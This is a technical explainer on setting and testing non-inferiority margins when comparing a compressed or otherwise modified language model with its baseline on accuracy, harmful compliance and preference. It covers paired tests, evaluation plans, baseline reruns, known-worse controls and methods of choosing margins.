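# Non-inferiority margins for comparing a modified AI model with its baseline on capability, safety and preference

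## What a non-inferiority margin is and why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-inferiority margin is how much worse a new version can be than the old one and still be acceptable. Evaluators set it before they compare the two. The term comes from drug trials. For language models, it is useful when a developer changes a working model for some reason other than quality, usually cost or speed, and wants assurance that the new model is not worse than the original by more than the margin.

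Such changes include quantization, which stores each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits; pruning, which removes some weights; fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data; and a new serving method, which changes the software or hardware that runs the model. A new serving method can alter the model's answers even if it nominally leaves the model unchanged. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding: the order in which a computer adds up rounded numbers affects the total, so the same model may answer differently on other hardware or in a different batch of requests. The baseline is the original model together with its serving set-up, and the modified model is the result of the change.

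Testing whether a modified model is worse than its baseline requires different evidence from testing whether it is worse by more than its developer accepts. The first question concerns any loss, however small. Few changes leave a model's accuracy exactly where it was, so a test with enough items will usually detect a difference. The second question can't be answered until someone specifies the largest acceptable loss. A developer may readily accept losing half a point of accuracy, for example, if the change saves most of the memory the model uses.

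Non-inferiority testing began in medicine. Where an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving some trial patients a placebo is hard to justify, so researchers compare the new drug with the established one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set amount. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), describes this design mainly as an indirect way of proving that the new drug works at all. A developer who has compressed a model has a simpler aim, which is to show that the compressed model is not unacceptably worse than the original. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) lists the equivalent aim for treatments under two headings: relative efficacy, where the new treatment must not be worse than the old by more than an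 acceptable amount, and non-inferior safety, where it must not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by too much.

### The hypotheses, the error rate and power

Take an invented case. A developer runs a language model whose weights take 16 bits each and has made a 4-bit build of it. The build may replace the original if it passes on three outcomes:

- Benchmark accuracy, with a margin of 2 percentage points (pp). A percentage point is the unit of an absolute difference between two rates, so a fall from 50% to 48% is a loss of 2 pp.
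- Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content, as labelled by a stated grader. The margin is a rise of 1 pp.
- Preference score, the build's share of wins over the original in side-by-side judgements, with a tie counted as half. It may be no lower than 47%. A score of 50% would mean that the judges favour neither model, so the margin is 3 pp.

Start with accuracy. Call the true loss L: the baseline's accuracy minus the modified model's, over the whole range of tasks that the benchmark items represent. With m for the margin, the hypotheses are

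$$H_0: L \ge m \qquad\qquad H_1: L < m$$

The null hypothesis, H₀, is what the test assumes unless there is enough evidence against it. In a test for a difference, the null is that L equals zero. Here the null is that the modified model is unacceptably worse, so the developer needs evidence that it is not. The same hypotheses apply to the other two outcomes, but L is defined differently for each. For harmful compliance, L is the modified model's rate minus the baseline's, and for preference, it is 50% minus the preference score.

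A finite run can lead to the wrong decision, and the worse error is to pass a model whose true loss is m or more. The one-sided error rate, α, caps the probability of that error. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the loss and passes the model only if the bound is below m. The method used must give a bound below the true loss in at most a fraction α of repeated runs. Both drug regulators set α at 2.5%, which makes the bound the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models with an accuracy margin of 2 points, does the same. Other work on models uses 5% and the upper end of a 90% interval. A pass under either convention is a decision "with controlled error", as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) puts it, and does not prove that the true loss is below the margin.

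The opposite mistake is to fail a model whose true loss is below the margin. Power is the chance that the test passes a modified model with a specified true loss below the margin. It grows with the number of items and shrinks as the true loss nears the margin. For example, a model with a true loss of 1.9 pp is acceptable under a 2 pp margin but will still fail most runs of any practical size. Nettiksimmons's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, an otherwise clear introduction for industry, incorrectly states that a slightly worse version needs fewer observations. The error comes from a formula that subtracts the margin where it should add it.

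### Four readings of an interval

The conclusion depends mostly on where the confidence interval for the loss lies relative to zero and m. The intervals below are invented and use a margin of 2 pp. Positive numbers mean the modified model did worse.

| Interval for the loss | Excludes zero? | Lies wholly below 2 pp? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 1.3 pp | no | yes | clearly within the margin |
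| 0.3 to 1.7 pp | yes | yes | worse, but within the margin |
| 2.4 to 4.6 pp | yes | no, wholly above | worse than the margin allows |
| −1.5 to 3.1 pp | no | no, it contains 2 pp | inconclusive |

A test for a difference uses only the second column. It finds "no significant difference" both for the interval that ends at 1.3 pp and for the one that ends at 3.1 pp, though only the first rules out a 2 pp loss. It also finds a significant difference both for a loss of about 1 pp, which the developer had agreed to accept, and for a loss of about 3.5 pp, which the developer had not.

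A new drug can be inferior to the control and still meet the non-inferiority standard. The FDA includes this among its standard outcomes, although many people find it contradictory. The same can happen with language models. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with quantized attention and a quantized cache of earlier tokens. It lost 0.79 pp across several benchmarks, with a p-value of about 0.00002, so the degradation is real beyond reasonable doubt. That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 pp and an interval for the loss from about 0.4 to 1.2 pp. The model would still pass under a 2 pp margin, because the whole interval is below 2 pp.

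An interval such as 0.5 to 3 pp is also inconclusive. The developer can conclude that there is a loss but not how large it is, and so still cannot say whether it is acceptable.

### Paired results, and what a small run cannot rule out

Because both models answer the same benchmark items, their results come in pairs, and a 2×2 table holds everything that a pass-or-fail comparison needs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a real case that Singh used as a feasibility check: Llama-2-7B against a version compressed with the quantization method GPTQ, on 1,170 items of the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. The two models got different results on 74 items, and the compressed one scored 1.03 pp lower. Those two figures fix the off-diagonal counts:

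| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | d | b = 43 |
| **Baseline wrong** | c = 31 | a |

The 1,096 items in a and d, where both models failed or both succeeded, drop out of the comparison. The baseline's accuracy is (b + d)/n and the modified model's is (c + d)/n, so the observed loss is (b − c)/n, here 12/1,170. The 74 items in b and c are the discordant pairs, which some papers call flips. They make up 6.3% of all items, and this share is the discordance rate. An analyst who ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as separate samples overstates the uncertainty. For a typical case, with accuracy near 50% and a discordance rate of 10%, Kübler and colleagues put the overstatement at a factor of about 2.2.

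A simple paired 95% interval for how much worse the GPTQ version is runs from −0.4 to 2.5 pp. Because the interval contains zero, a model card could truthfully report no significant difference. But it also contains 2 pp, so the run is inconclusive at that margin. The 90% interval reaches 2.2 pp, so it is inconclusive too.

If the rates of discordance stayed the same, a run of 200 items would give an interval of about −2.5 to 4.5 pp. A run of 10,000 would give about 0.5 to 1.5 pp, and the verdict would become "worse, but within the margin". The finding of "no significant difference" at 200 and at 1,170 items was therefore due to the size of the run. The difference test gives developers the wrong incentive, because an evaluation with fewer items is more likely to produce the reassuring result. Under a non-inferiority test, a small run usually fails.

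Nettiksimmons compares a difference test with 80% power to searching four-fifths of a room for a backpack. Someone who hasn't found it should hesitate to conclude that it isn't in the room. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, goes further and argues that no sample size solves this problem in principle, since a sceptic can always attribute a non-significant result to poor precision. A margin solves it by specifying a difference that the data can rule out.

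Statisticians have long known that a non-significant difference does not establish non-inferiority, but researchers still make this mistake. A 2012 review of telemedicine trials, *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, found nine articles that tested against a margin and seven that claimed non-inferiority after a test for a difference showed no significant difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns engineers and computer scientists against the same inference in claims of the form "same accuracy with less energy".

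Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, gives an example of a loss that was not statistically significant but could still have exceeded the margin. On 542 programming tasks, the 4-bit file of the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 3.3 pp below the 16-bit file. After correction for testing four model sizes, the p-value was 0.142, which is not significant by the usual standard. The 90% interval for the loss, which was not corrected, ran from 0.9 to 5.7 pp. Because the interval extended beyond the 3 pp margin, Patodiya recorded non-inferiority as "not shown". A paper that reported only the p-value could have presented the 4-bit file as harmless.

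Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks whether b exceeds c by more than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that the two accuracies are equal, which makes it good at catching small degradations that cruder methods miss while limiting false alarms. But a non-significant result is only weak evidence that a build has not degraded, so a developer who wants to claim that the build is good enough has to test against the margin.

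Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task, from public item-by-item records. When these comparisons detected no difference, they usually did not establish equivalence either. The older part, 1,398 comparisons of mostly volunteer-made quantizations from around 2023, showed a detectable difference in 26.5% of cases and equivalence within 2 pp in 4.9%. In 69.2%, the data supported neither conclusion. This undecided share was higher, at 77.7%, in the newer part, which had 309 comparisons from one vendor and gentler compression. The counts also imply that eleven comparisons were both detectably different and equivalent within 2 pp. The records include only what people chose to publish, so the shares do not describe quantization in general, but they suggest that ordinary benchmark runs are usually inconclusive.

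### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test only has to rule out a loss as large as the margin, m, so the modified model can pass however much better it is than its baseline. An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain of m, so it consists of two one-sided tests. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that running each at 5% amounts to requiring that the whole 90% interval lie between −m and +m.

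Patodiya's 3-billion-parameter model shows the difference between non-inferiority and equivalence. The interval for the 4-bit file's loss ran from −3.1 to 0.6 pp, so the file was non-inferior at 3 pp. It was not equivalent, but only because it might have been 3.1 pp better. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the interval was −2.6 to 2.2 pp, which met both standards. A non-inferiority test suits a developer deciding whether to ship a cheaper build, who would not normally mind a possible gain. Saying that a compressed model "matches" the original is a claim of equivalence, so it also requires the equivalence test.

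Patodiya chose the 3 pp margin after seeing the data, and discloses this. The verdicts would be the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 pp, a narrow range. With the 2 pp margin from the invented example, only the 3-billion model's 4-bit file would have been non-inferior, because the upper bounds for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models were 2.2 and 2.6 pp. An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the data can often determine the conclusion, so the definition of a margin includes when it is chosen.

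### What published claims of "no loss" report

Singh published an audit in August 2026 of whether claims about compressed models meet this standard. Singh fixed the protocol in advance and searched three defined pools of sources: papers that introduce compression methods, official model cards and announcements, and documentation or blog posts from makers of serving software. A source qualified if it asserted, in prose or in a table caption, that a compressed model's benchmark quality was equal to the original's or negligibly different. The search produced 17 claims, seven from papers, seven from model cards or company blogs and three from vendor documents. One was dropped after a later full reading, leaving 16, because the quotation recorded for Red Hat's card for a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B did not appear in the card. Somebody had composed it from a table cell.

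None of the 16 declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model recovered. One vendor document acknowledges that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact", which is a good reason to state a margin.

None of the 16 released item-by-item outputs for the tasks behind its claim either, though three released them for other tasks. This gap is arguably more serious than a missing margin, because a reader can supply a margin but cannot calculate b and c from two averages.

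Most of the evaluations were large enough. Singh applied a uniform margin of 2 pp and checked whether each had enough items for an equivalence test with 80% power. The calculation was not possible for five of the 16 claims. Of the other 11, ten had enough items, and the result for the eleventh, from the original GPTQ paper, depended on the assumed discordance rate. No source reported its own discordance rate, so Singh took the rates from the collection of public comparisons. The calculation also assumes that compression caused no true loss, so it gives the smallest number of items that could suffice. A tighter margin would have required more items.

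Singh judged the evidence and did not call any claim false, and considers several very probably correct. Sixteen sources from three chosen frames also cannot show how common the practice is across the field.

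## Fixing the baseline, the test items and the scoring before the run

A 2 pp margin limits the difference between two measured scores, so it means little until the developer has fixed how to measure them. Besides the model, a score depends on the test items, the prompts, the serving software and hardware, the limit on answer length, and the rule that picks the final answer out of the model's text. Several of these can move a score by more than 2 pp. If they differ between the two runs, the comparison mixes their effect with that of the modification. If the developer can change them after seeing the results, they could choose settings that bring the difference within the margin.

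### How far scoring alone can move a result

Singh tested the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 items from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The evaluation software, a widely used open-source package, has two filters for finding the final answer in the model's text. The strict filter accepts only a number that directly follows four hash signs. The model tended to put a dollar sign in between, and the filter rejected those answers. It rejected 617 of the 1,000, including 336 that Singh's own scoring program marked correct. Changing the filter raised the reported accuracy on the same text from 0.232 to 0.566, a shift of 33 pp, which is almost 17 times the margin in the invented example.

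The strict filter can distort a paired comparison even though both models go through it, because quantization can change how a model formats its answers. A 4-bit build that dropped the dollar sign would gain many points without solving any more problems. The filter can also hide a loss. If a build's true accuracy fell by 3 pp, spread evenly over the problems that the original solves, the filter would show a loss of about 1.2 pp, well within a 2 pp margin, because it credits only about 41% of those correct answers.

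Singh then changed one setting at a time on the same model and counted how many of 200 GSM8K items changed between right and wrong. In the table, "chat template" means the markers that present a prompt to the model as a conversation turn.

| Set-up (same 16-bit model throughout) | Accuracy | Items that changed result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: chat template on, three worked examples in the user's message, flexible filter | 57.5% | – |
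| Worked examples as separate turns | 51.5% | 24.0% |
| Software defaults: no chat template, five examples | 49.5% | 30.0% |
| No chat template | 47.5% | 32.0% |
| Strict filter | 12.0% | 45.5% |

For comparison, ten 4-bit builds of this model changed the result on 28.7% of the items on average, so three of the four set-up changes affected more items than quantization did. The direction of the change in score isn't predictable either. Turning the template off raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, by 4.5 pp. These results come from one small model and a few hundred items, so other models may well be less sensitive. Still, they are reason enough for the developer to run both models instead of comparing a new build with a baseline score copied from a model card.

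### A written plan

Official guidance does not yet provide a ready-made plan for this comparison. Early in 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft about running benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results or how to test safeguards, including automated tests of refusal.

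The plan below is invented, like the 4-bit build it is for. "Temperature" sets how random the model's choice of words is.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The 16-bit weights, identified by a file hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents); chat template; serving software and version; type and number of GPUs; batch settings |
| Modified model | The 4-bit file that will ship, identified by its hash; serving set-up identical to the baseline's |
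| Items | Numbered lists of benchmark questions, harmful requests and user prompts; nothing from the pilot run |
| Prompts | One system prompt; chat template on; three worked examples in the user's message for mathematics, none elsewhere |
| Decoding | Temperature 0 for accuracy and harmful compliance; the product's own temperature for preference, with listed random seeds |
| Token limit | 2,048 per answer for both models; no second chance for an answer that reaches the limit; a count of such answers for each model |
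| Answer extraction | The last number or option letter, ignoring currency signs, commas and spaces; version of the extraction code |
| Graders | Model version and instructions for the harm grader and the preference judge; the judge sees each pair in both orders |
| Failed runs | Up to three reruns with the same seed; any remaining failure counts against the 4-bit build; an item drops out only if the item itself is faulty for both models |
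| Baseline check | The baseline's accuracy must fall in a range set from an earlier reference run |
| Controls | A second run of the baseline, which must pass; a deliberately degraded model, which must fail |
| Analysis | A one-sided test of each loss against its margin: 2 pp for accuracy, 1 pp for harmful compliance, 3 pp for preference; the build must pass all three. Item counts and α go in after the pilot run and before the final run |
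| Changes | Date, reason, and whether anyone had already seen results |

The entry for the modified model names the file as well as the method, because the same method can produce noticeably different builds. GPTQ, for example, adjusts the weights using sample text. Singh made five GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B that differed only in the random draw of that text. Their MMLU scores spanned 6.4 percentage points, so a pass for one build would have been little evidence that the others would pass.

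Listing the items makes it possible to check that both models were tested on the same ones, which average scores don't show. In the public records that Singh collected, the baseline run and the quantized run for some tasks had no items in common. Singh accepted an item only if both models had received an identical prompt, and dropped the whole comparison if fewer than 99% of the shared items met that condition.

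The token limit in the test should match the one in the product, because a modified model may write longer answers than its baseline. If more of its answers are cut off, its score falls even where its reasoning is sound. That drop is a real loss only if the product has the same limit; otherwise it is an artefact of the test.

Failed runs can bias the comparison if the developer investigates only the disappointing ones, because the corrections will mostly favour the modified model. The plan for Singh's own experiment required any failed job to be rerun with the same seed. If the serving software changed, the new results had to be kept as a separate set and could not silently replace the old ones. Singh also used a trusted reference run to set an acceptable range for the baseline. The baseline initially fell outside this range, and Singh revised the range in a dated amendment before anyone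 had looked at the accuracy results. Such an amendment is legitimate, but the check is more useful if the developer also finds out why the baseline missed the range.

Even a careful plan can contain mistakes. Singh's plan specified one worked example for GSM8K to match an earlier configuration, but that configuration used three. The setting was an on-off switch, and someone had read its value of 1 as a count. In Singh's audit of published claims, a different reading of an ambiguous phrase about which margin to apply changed the number of claims with too few items from one to five. Singh withdrew a published figure of four after ten days and returned to one.

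The analysis code can also depart from the plan. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one direction from a model's internal activity would damage its abilities. Their plan allowed a loss of less than 2% on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test, but the code allowed losses of 5%, 10% and 15%. An earlier draft had also treated the GSM8K limit as two-sided, so a rise from 0.76 to 0.81 would have counted as a failure. They disclose all of this, and their Llama model also passes under the original limits. A simple precaution is to run the code on made-up results with a known verdict before the real ones arrive.

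In their limits, "2%" means 2% of the baseline's score, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.22 is a loss of 12%, although it is only 3 percentage points. If a plan gives the limit only as "2%", the choice between a share of the baseline's score and percentage points stays open until the results are in.

### Running the baseline against itself

Even with every setting fixed, the same model can give different results on two runs because of the rounding effects that Kübler and colleagues describe. Running the baseline twice and treating the second run as the modified model shows how much this matters. Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 items. They also tried three changes that in theory do not change a model's answers.

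| Second run of the same model | Items that changed result | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 pp |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 pp |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.73% | +0.14 pp |
| Different serving software | 2.76% | +0.08 pp |

None of the four showed a significant loss. In the plain rerun, about 330 items changed result, but gains and losses almost cancelled. Differences were larger on individual tasks. For example, the A100 run scored 0.53 pp higher on one set of reasoning puzzles. They would also be larger on a smaller benchmark. At these rates, two runs of one model on 1,000 items would usually score within 0.7 to 1 pp of each other, which is one starting point for choosing a margin. Models that reason at length before answering may vary far more. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes that should in theory be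 harmless moved the accuracy of such models by up to 9%.

Reruns also help interpret the discordance rate, because some of the discordant pairs between a baseline and a quantized build would have appeared without quantization. One 8-bit build of Llama-3.3 70B changed the result on 3.2% of items, hardly more than the 8B model did when it moved to other hardware. A high rate does not prove damage. An 8-bit build of the 8B model changed 8.7% of the results and lost no accuracy, while the version with the quantized cache changed 9.0% and did get worse.

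If the modified model will run on different serving software from the baseline, a single comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. In the study, a 4-bit build of the 70B model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the build on other software, which pointed to a bug in the original software. A developer about to ship on the original software would be right to reject the build, since users would get the faulty version, but someone who saw only the scores would blame the quantization. Running both models on both sets of software would show how much each change contributed to the drop.

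### Whether the test can detect a loss

Having too few items makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but a worse model can still pass if the items are poorly chosen. Suppose the baseline and a clearly worse model both answer 995 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, each answering two that the other misses. The observed loss is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 pp, and the worse model easily passes a 2 pp margin.

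In drug trials, assay sensitivity is the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Without it, a trial that aims to show a difference will find none, but a non-inferiority trial can make a useless drug look acceptable. The FDA's guideline on choosing control groups therefore covers both historical evidence that trials of this kind detect a drug's effect and the proper conduct of the present trial. Some trials also test assay sensitivity directly by comparing the new drug, the established drug and a placebo, a design Ng describes in *Three Treatment Groups*. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a poor new drug either.

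Benchmarks can lack assay sensitivity when the baseline scores very low, as well as when it scores very high. In Li and colleagues' ability checks, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.106 on MMLU and zero on the programming test. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and a result that far below chance suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Passing the MMLU check would therefore give almost no evidence about what the model knows, and the programming check can't detect a loss because the score can't fall below zero. Li and colleagues rightly call both checks uninterpretable. They failed the model on GSM8K instead, where its score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. On 100 items, that is a net change of three, which is weak evidence of a real loss.

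Some researchers have checked the baseline first to avoid comparisons in which it scores too low to show a loss. Kübler and colleagues left the mathematics task out of their 70B comparison because a parsing mismatch put even the original model's score close to zero. Singh chose a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over the 1-billion-parameter one because the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy was too low to leave room for a drop.

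A test can miss a loss even when the baseline's score on it is reasonable. To check for this, the developer can add a known-worse control, which plays the role of a placebo in a clinical trial. The control is a copy of the baseline degraded on purpose, for instance by quantizing it to very few bits or adding noise to its weights, and it takes the same test. If the control passes, the test can't support a claim that the modified model is non-inferior.

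The control needs a loss not far above the margin, because a model reduced to gibberish would show only that the test can detect severe damage. Kübler and colleagues tested a pruned version of Llama-3.1 8B that lost 2.59 pp, with an interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.2 pp, which is about as close to a 2 pp margin as a useful control can be. They needed about 25,000 items to get an interval that narrow. With 1,000 items and the pruned model's discordance rate of 21%, the observed loss would have to be nearly 5 pp for the whole interval to lie above 2 pp.

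The control's whole interval must lie above the margin, and the second run of the baseline must pass. Simply not passing is not enough for the control, because an imprecise test fails every model. The baseline rerun changes far fewer results than quantization does, so it can pass even when the test has too few items for the real build.

There must also be separate evidence that the control is worse, from its construction or from another benchmark. Otherwise, if the control passes, readers can't tell whether the test is insensitive or the control is not much worse.

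Each of the three outcomes needs its own control. A model with damaged weights may well become less harmful because it can no longer write usable instructions, so a better control for harmful compliance is a version of the baseline that the developer has fine-tuned to refuse less often. This control will also show whether the grader overlooks harmful answers. For preference, a smaller model from the same family would work.

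### Choosing items that can change

Some items are more useful than others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks by dividing signal by noise. Signal is how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different models, and noise is how much one model's score varies between the last checkpoints of its training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio were better at predicting from small models which training data would work best for large ones. More items did not always help, as a selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full set.

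These results apply only in part to a quantized build, which has no training steps between it and its baseline, so rerun noise is more relevant there. The most useful tasks also differed between small and large models, so tasks selected on one size may not suit another. A developer who tests 16 subjects has evidence only about those 16, and won't detect that the build got worse at law if law is not among them.

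Kübler and colleagues recommend removing individual items whose results are unlikely to change, because items on which both models agree drop out of the comparison but still take time to run. They tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Removing those nearly halved the benchmark. (Subtraction leaves 6,428 questions, but the paper reports 6,807.) The shorter version kept 2,116 of the 2,472 discordant pairs for a 4-bit build, and 1,662 of 1,864 for the version with the quantized cache.

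Shortening the benchmark to 6,807 questions is a worthwhile trade-off for detecting a difference, but a non-inferiority claim needs more care, starting with the margin. On the full benchmark, a 2 pp margin is a net loss of about 241 questions. The same loss is 3.5 pp of the shortened benchmark, so a developer who keeps the 2 pp margin unintentionally makes the standard almost twice as strict.

Discarding questions can also hide a loss. The 4-bit build changed the result on 356 of the discarded questions. If all of those changes had been for the worse, they would amount to 3.0 pp of the full benchmark, which is more than the margin. Some were presumably gains, but a question that the original always answers correctly can only change for the worse, and those are the questions that would reveal new errors. A compromise is to keep a random sample of the stable questions and weight them to count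 as much as all the stable questions did in the full benchmark. This test is still much shorter but can catch a build that starts to miss questions the original never missed.

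## Choosing the margin for a drop in capability scores

The plan allows the 4-bit build to lose up to 2 pp of benchmark accuracy but doesn't justify that figure. Researchers can estimate the smallest loss that would matter to users, require the modified model to keep a set share of the baseline's advantage over some alternative, base the margin on how much scores vary by chance, or adopt a figure that others use. Only the first two methods address whether a loss is acceptable. Chance variation mainly limits how small a loss the test can rule out, and the merit of an adopted figure depends on the reasoning of whoever set it.

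### The smallest loss that matters

When a developer changes a model to save money, they can look for the largest loss worth accepting by comparing the saving with the cost of the extra errors. If the change saves an amount s per answer and each wrong answer costs c, the extra errors use up the whole saving when the loss of accuracy reaches

$$L_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{s}{c}$$

The margin should be below this.

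In the invented example, suppose the original costs $4 per 1,000 answers to run and the 4-bit build costs $1.50, a saving of $2.50. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs 10 cents on average in repeated requests, support and the user's time. The saving then covers the cost of 25 extra wrong answers per 1,000, so the break-even loss is 2.5 pp. With a margin of 2 pp, a build whose true loss is within the margin still saves at least 50 cents per 1,000 answers overall.

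*Confidence Is Not a Promise* does a similar calculation for software that makes some decisions itself and passes the rest to a person. Stricter limits on what the software may decide itself mean more reviews and fewer wrong actions. A change that adds 30 reviews and avoids two wrong actions is worthwhile only if one wrong action is worse than 15 extra reviews.

This method ties the margin to the consequences of errors, so the margin shrinks when errors are more serious. If a wrong answer cost a dollar, the break-even loss would be 0.25 pp. The weakness is that c is usually a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. The break-even loss is 5 pp if c is 5 cents and 1.25 pp if c is 20 cents. If the gain is speed, the developer must also put a value on a second of waiting.

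The developer keeps the saving while users bear much of the harm from errors, so a developer who counts only their own support costs will set too generous a margin. The calculation also needs a benchmark that resembles users' real requests, because a loss of 2 pp on exam questions may correspond to a larger or smaller loss in the product.

Finally, a large saving can appear to justify a very large loss. If each error costs only 1 cent, the break-even loss is 25 pp, but the developer would do better to switch to a different model long before the loss got that large. The next method accounts for that alternative.

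### Keeping a share of the baseline's advantage

Under the FDA's guidance, statisticians set the margin for a drug trial in two steps. They first use past trials to estimate M1, the whole effect of the established drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the established one by less than M1 still has some effect, but possibly very little, so they usually choose a smaller margin, M2, to keep as much of the effect as clinical judgement requires. For example, if the established drug's cure rate is 30 percentage points higher than a placebo's, M1 is 30 points, and a decision to keep at least half of the effect makes M2 15 points.

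For a language model, the alternative to the baseline takes the place of the placebo. The obvious alternative to a 4-bit build is a smaller 16-bit model that needs the same amount of memory. Suppose this smaller model scores 8 pp below the original in the invented example. Then M1 is 8 pp, because a build that loses more than that is worse than the smaller model and uses just as much memory. Requiring the build to keep three-quarters of the original's advantage over the smaller model gives a margin of 2 pp.

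*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) applied the same idea to image generators that learn from their own scores of the images they produce. Without outside scores, the generator's scores keep rising while its images get worse. Scoring every image with an outside model prevents this but raises the time per training step to 10.38 seconds. Chen and Pan wanted to know how few images they could score this way without losing too much quality. One version of their method, which used outside scores for about one image in 32, took 2.72 seconds per step.

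Their margin was the larger of half the improvement from judging every image and two bootstrap standard errors of the pretrained model's score (a measure of sampling error, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts). The first was larger in all four cases. The last column below shows the margin recalculated with the improvement measured relative to the pretrained generator, keeping the two-standard-error minimum.

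| Generator and benchmark | Every image judged | No outside judge | Margin used | Pretrained generator | Margin measured from the pretrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 56.0 | 44.9 | 5.55 | 49.5 | 3.25 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 79.0 | 74.5 | 2.25 | 76.9 | 1.16 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 76.8 | 69.4 | 3.70 | 73.0 | 2.30 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 85.9 | 82.1 | 1.90 | 85.0 | 0.96 |

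The recalculation matters because training without an outside judge made both generators worse than they were before training. Chen and Pan's reference point is like a placebo that harms patients, which makes the established treatment look more effective. That choice is reasonable for their question of how much outside judging a generator needs if it trains on its own scores. For someone deciding whether to train the generator at all, the relevant alternative is the pretrained version, and using it shrinks the margins by roughly 40 to 50%. The one-in-32 version would still pass on both generators, but a version with outside scores for one image in 64, which passed under the original margins, would fail.

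Model developers can measure M1 directly, which drug researchers can't do in a trial without a placebo group. The researchers have to assume that the established drug worked as well as it did in the past. If its true effect in the trial was less than 10 points, ruling out a loss of 10 points doesn't show that the new drug works, as the FDA warns. A developer can run the smaller model on the same benchmark. It is best to do this before the final run and to use the low end of the interval for the difference between the smaller model and the baseline, because a lucky baseline score would otherwise widen the margin.

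The method doesn't determine what share of the advantage to keep. Keeping half of the invented 8 pp advantage would give a margin of 4 pp instead of 2. Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version did not offer a new definition. The choice of alternative affects the margin even more. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the developer compares it with guessing, the advantage is 45 pp, and keeping half of it gives an absurd margin of 22.5 pp.

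### Margins from measurement noise

The third method sets the margin by how much scores differ when nothing relevant has changed. Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it in *ETA* for an AI agent that calls software tools, such as an airline's booking system. Their technique cuts the model's reasoning short once its next action seems settled and the tool's result has arrived. They measured quality as the share of 692 reference actions, across 155 tasks, that the agent matched.

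Mitra and colleagues ran five versions of the agent. Four comparisons between versions should have shown no difference, because the changes affected only scheduling or monitoring. The observed differences were 3.18, 2.02, −1.16 and −2.46 percentage points (pp). The researchers took the largest, 3.18 pp, as the margin before they looked at the effect of cutting the reasoning short. The new method ran 1.33 times as fast as the best earlier method and matched 2.02 pp more actions. It passed because the lower bound on that difference, −2.22 pp, was above −3.18 pp.

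The 3.18 pp margin is uncertain because it is the largest of four noisy differences. The comparison that produced it had a 95% interval from −1.2 to 7.6 pp. Without that comparison, the margin would have been 2.46 pp. The main result would still have passed, but the comparison with another earlier method, which had a lower bound of −3.11 pp, would have failed.

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, used a formula instead. They added a small decision model to a biomedical research agent and wanted to show that the agent's scores did not suffer. They ran the original agent several times on each benchmark and set the margin at

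$$m = \frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's average score between runs and R is the number of runs. With the planned five runs, the margin is 1.25σ. The 2.8 comes from the usual calculation of how large an effect a study can detect with 80% power, though Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they use it here as a margin.

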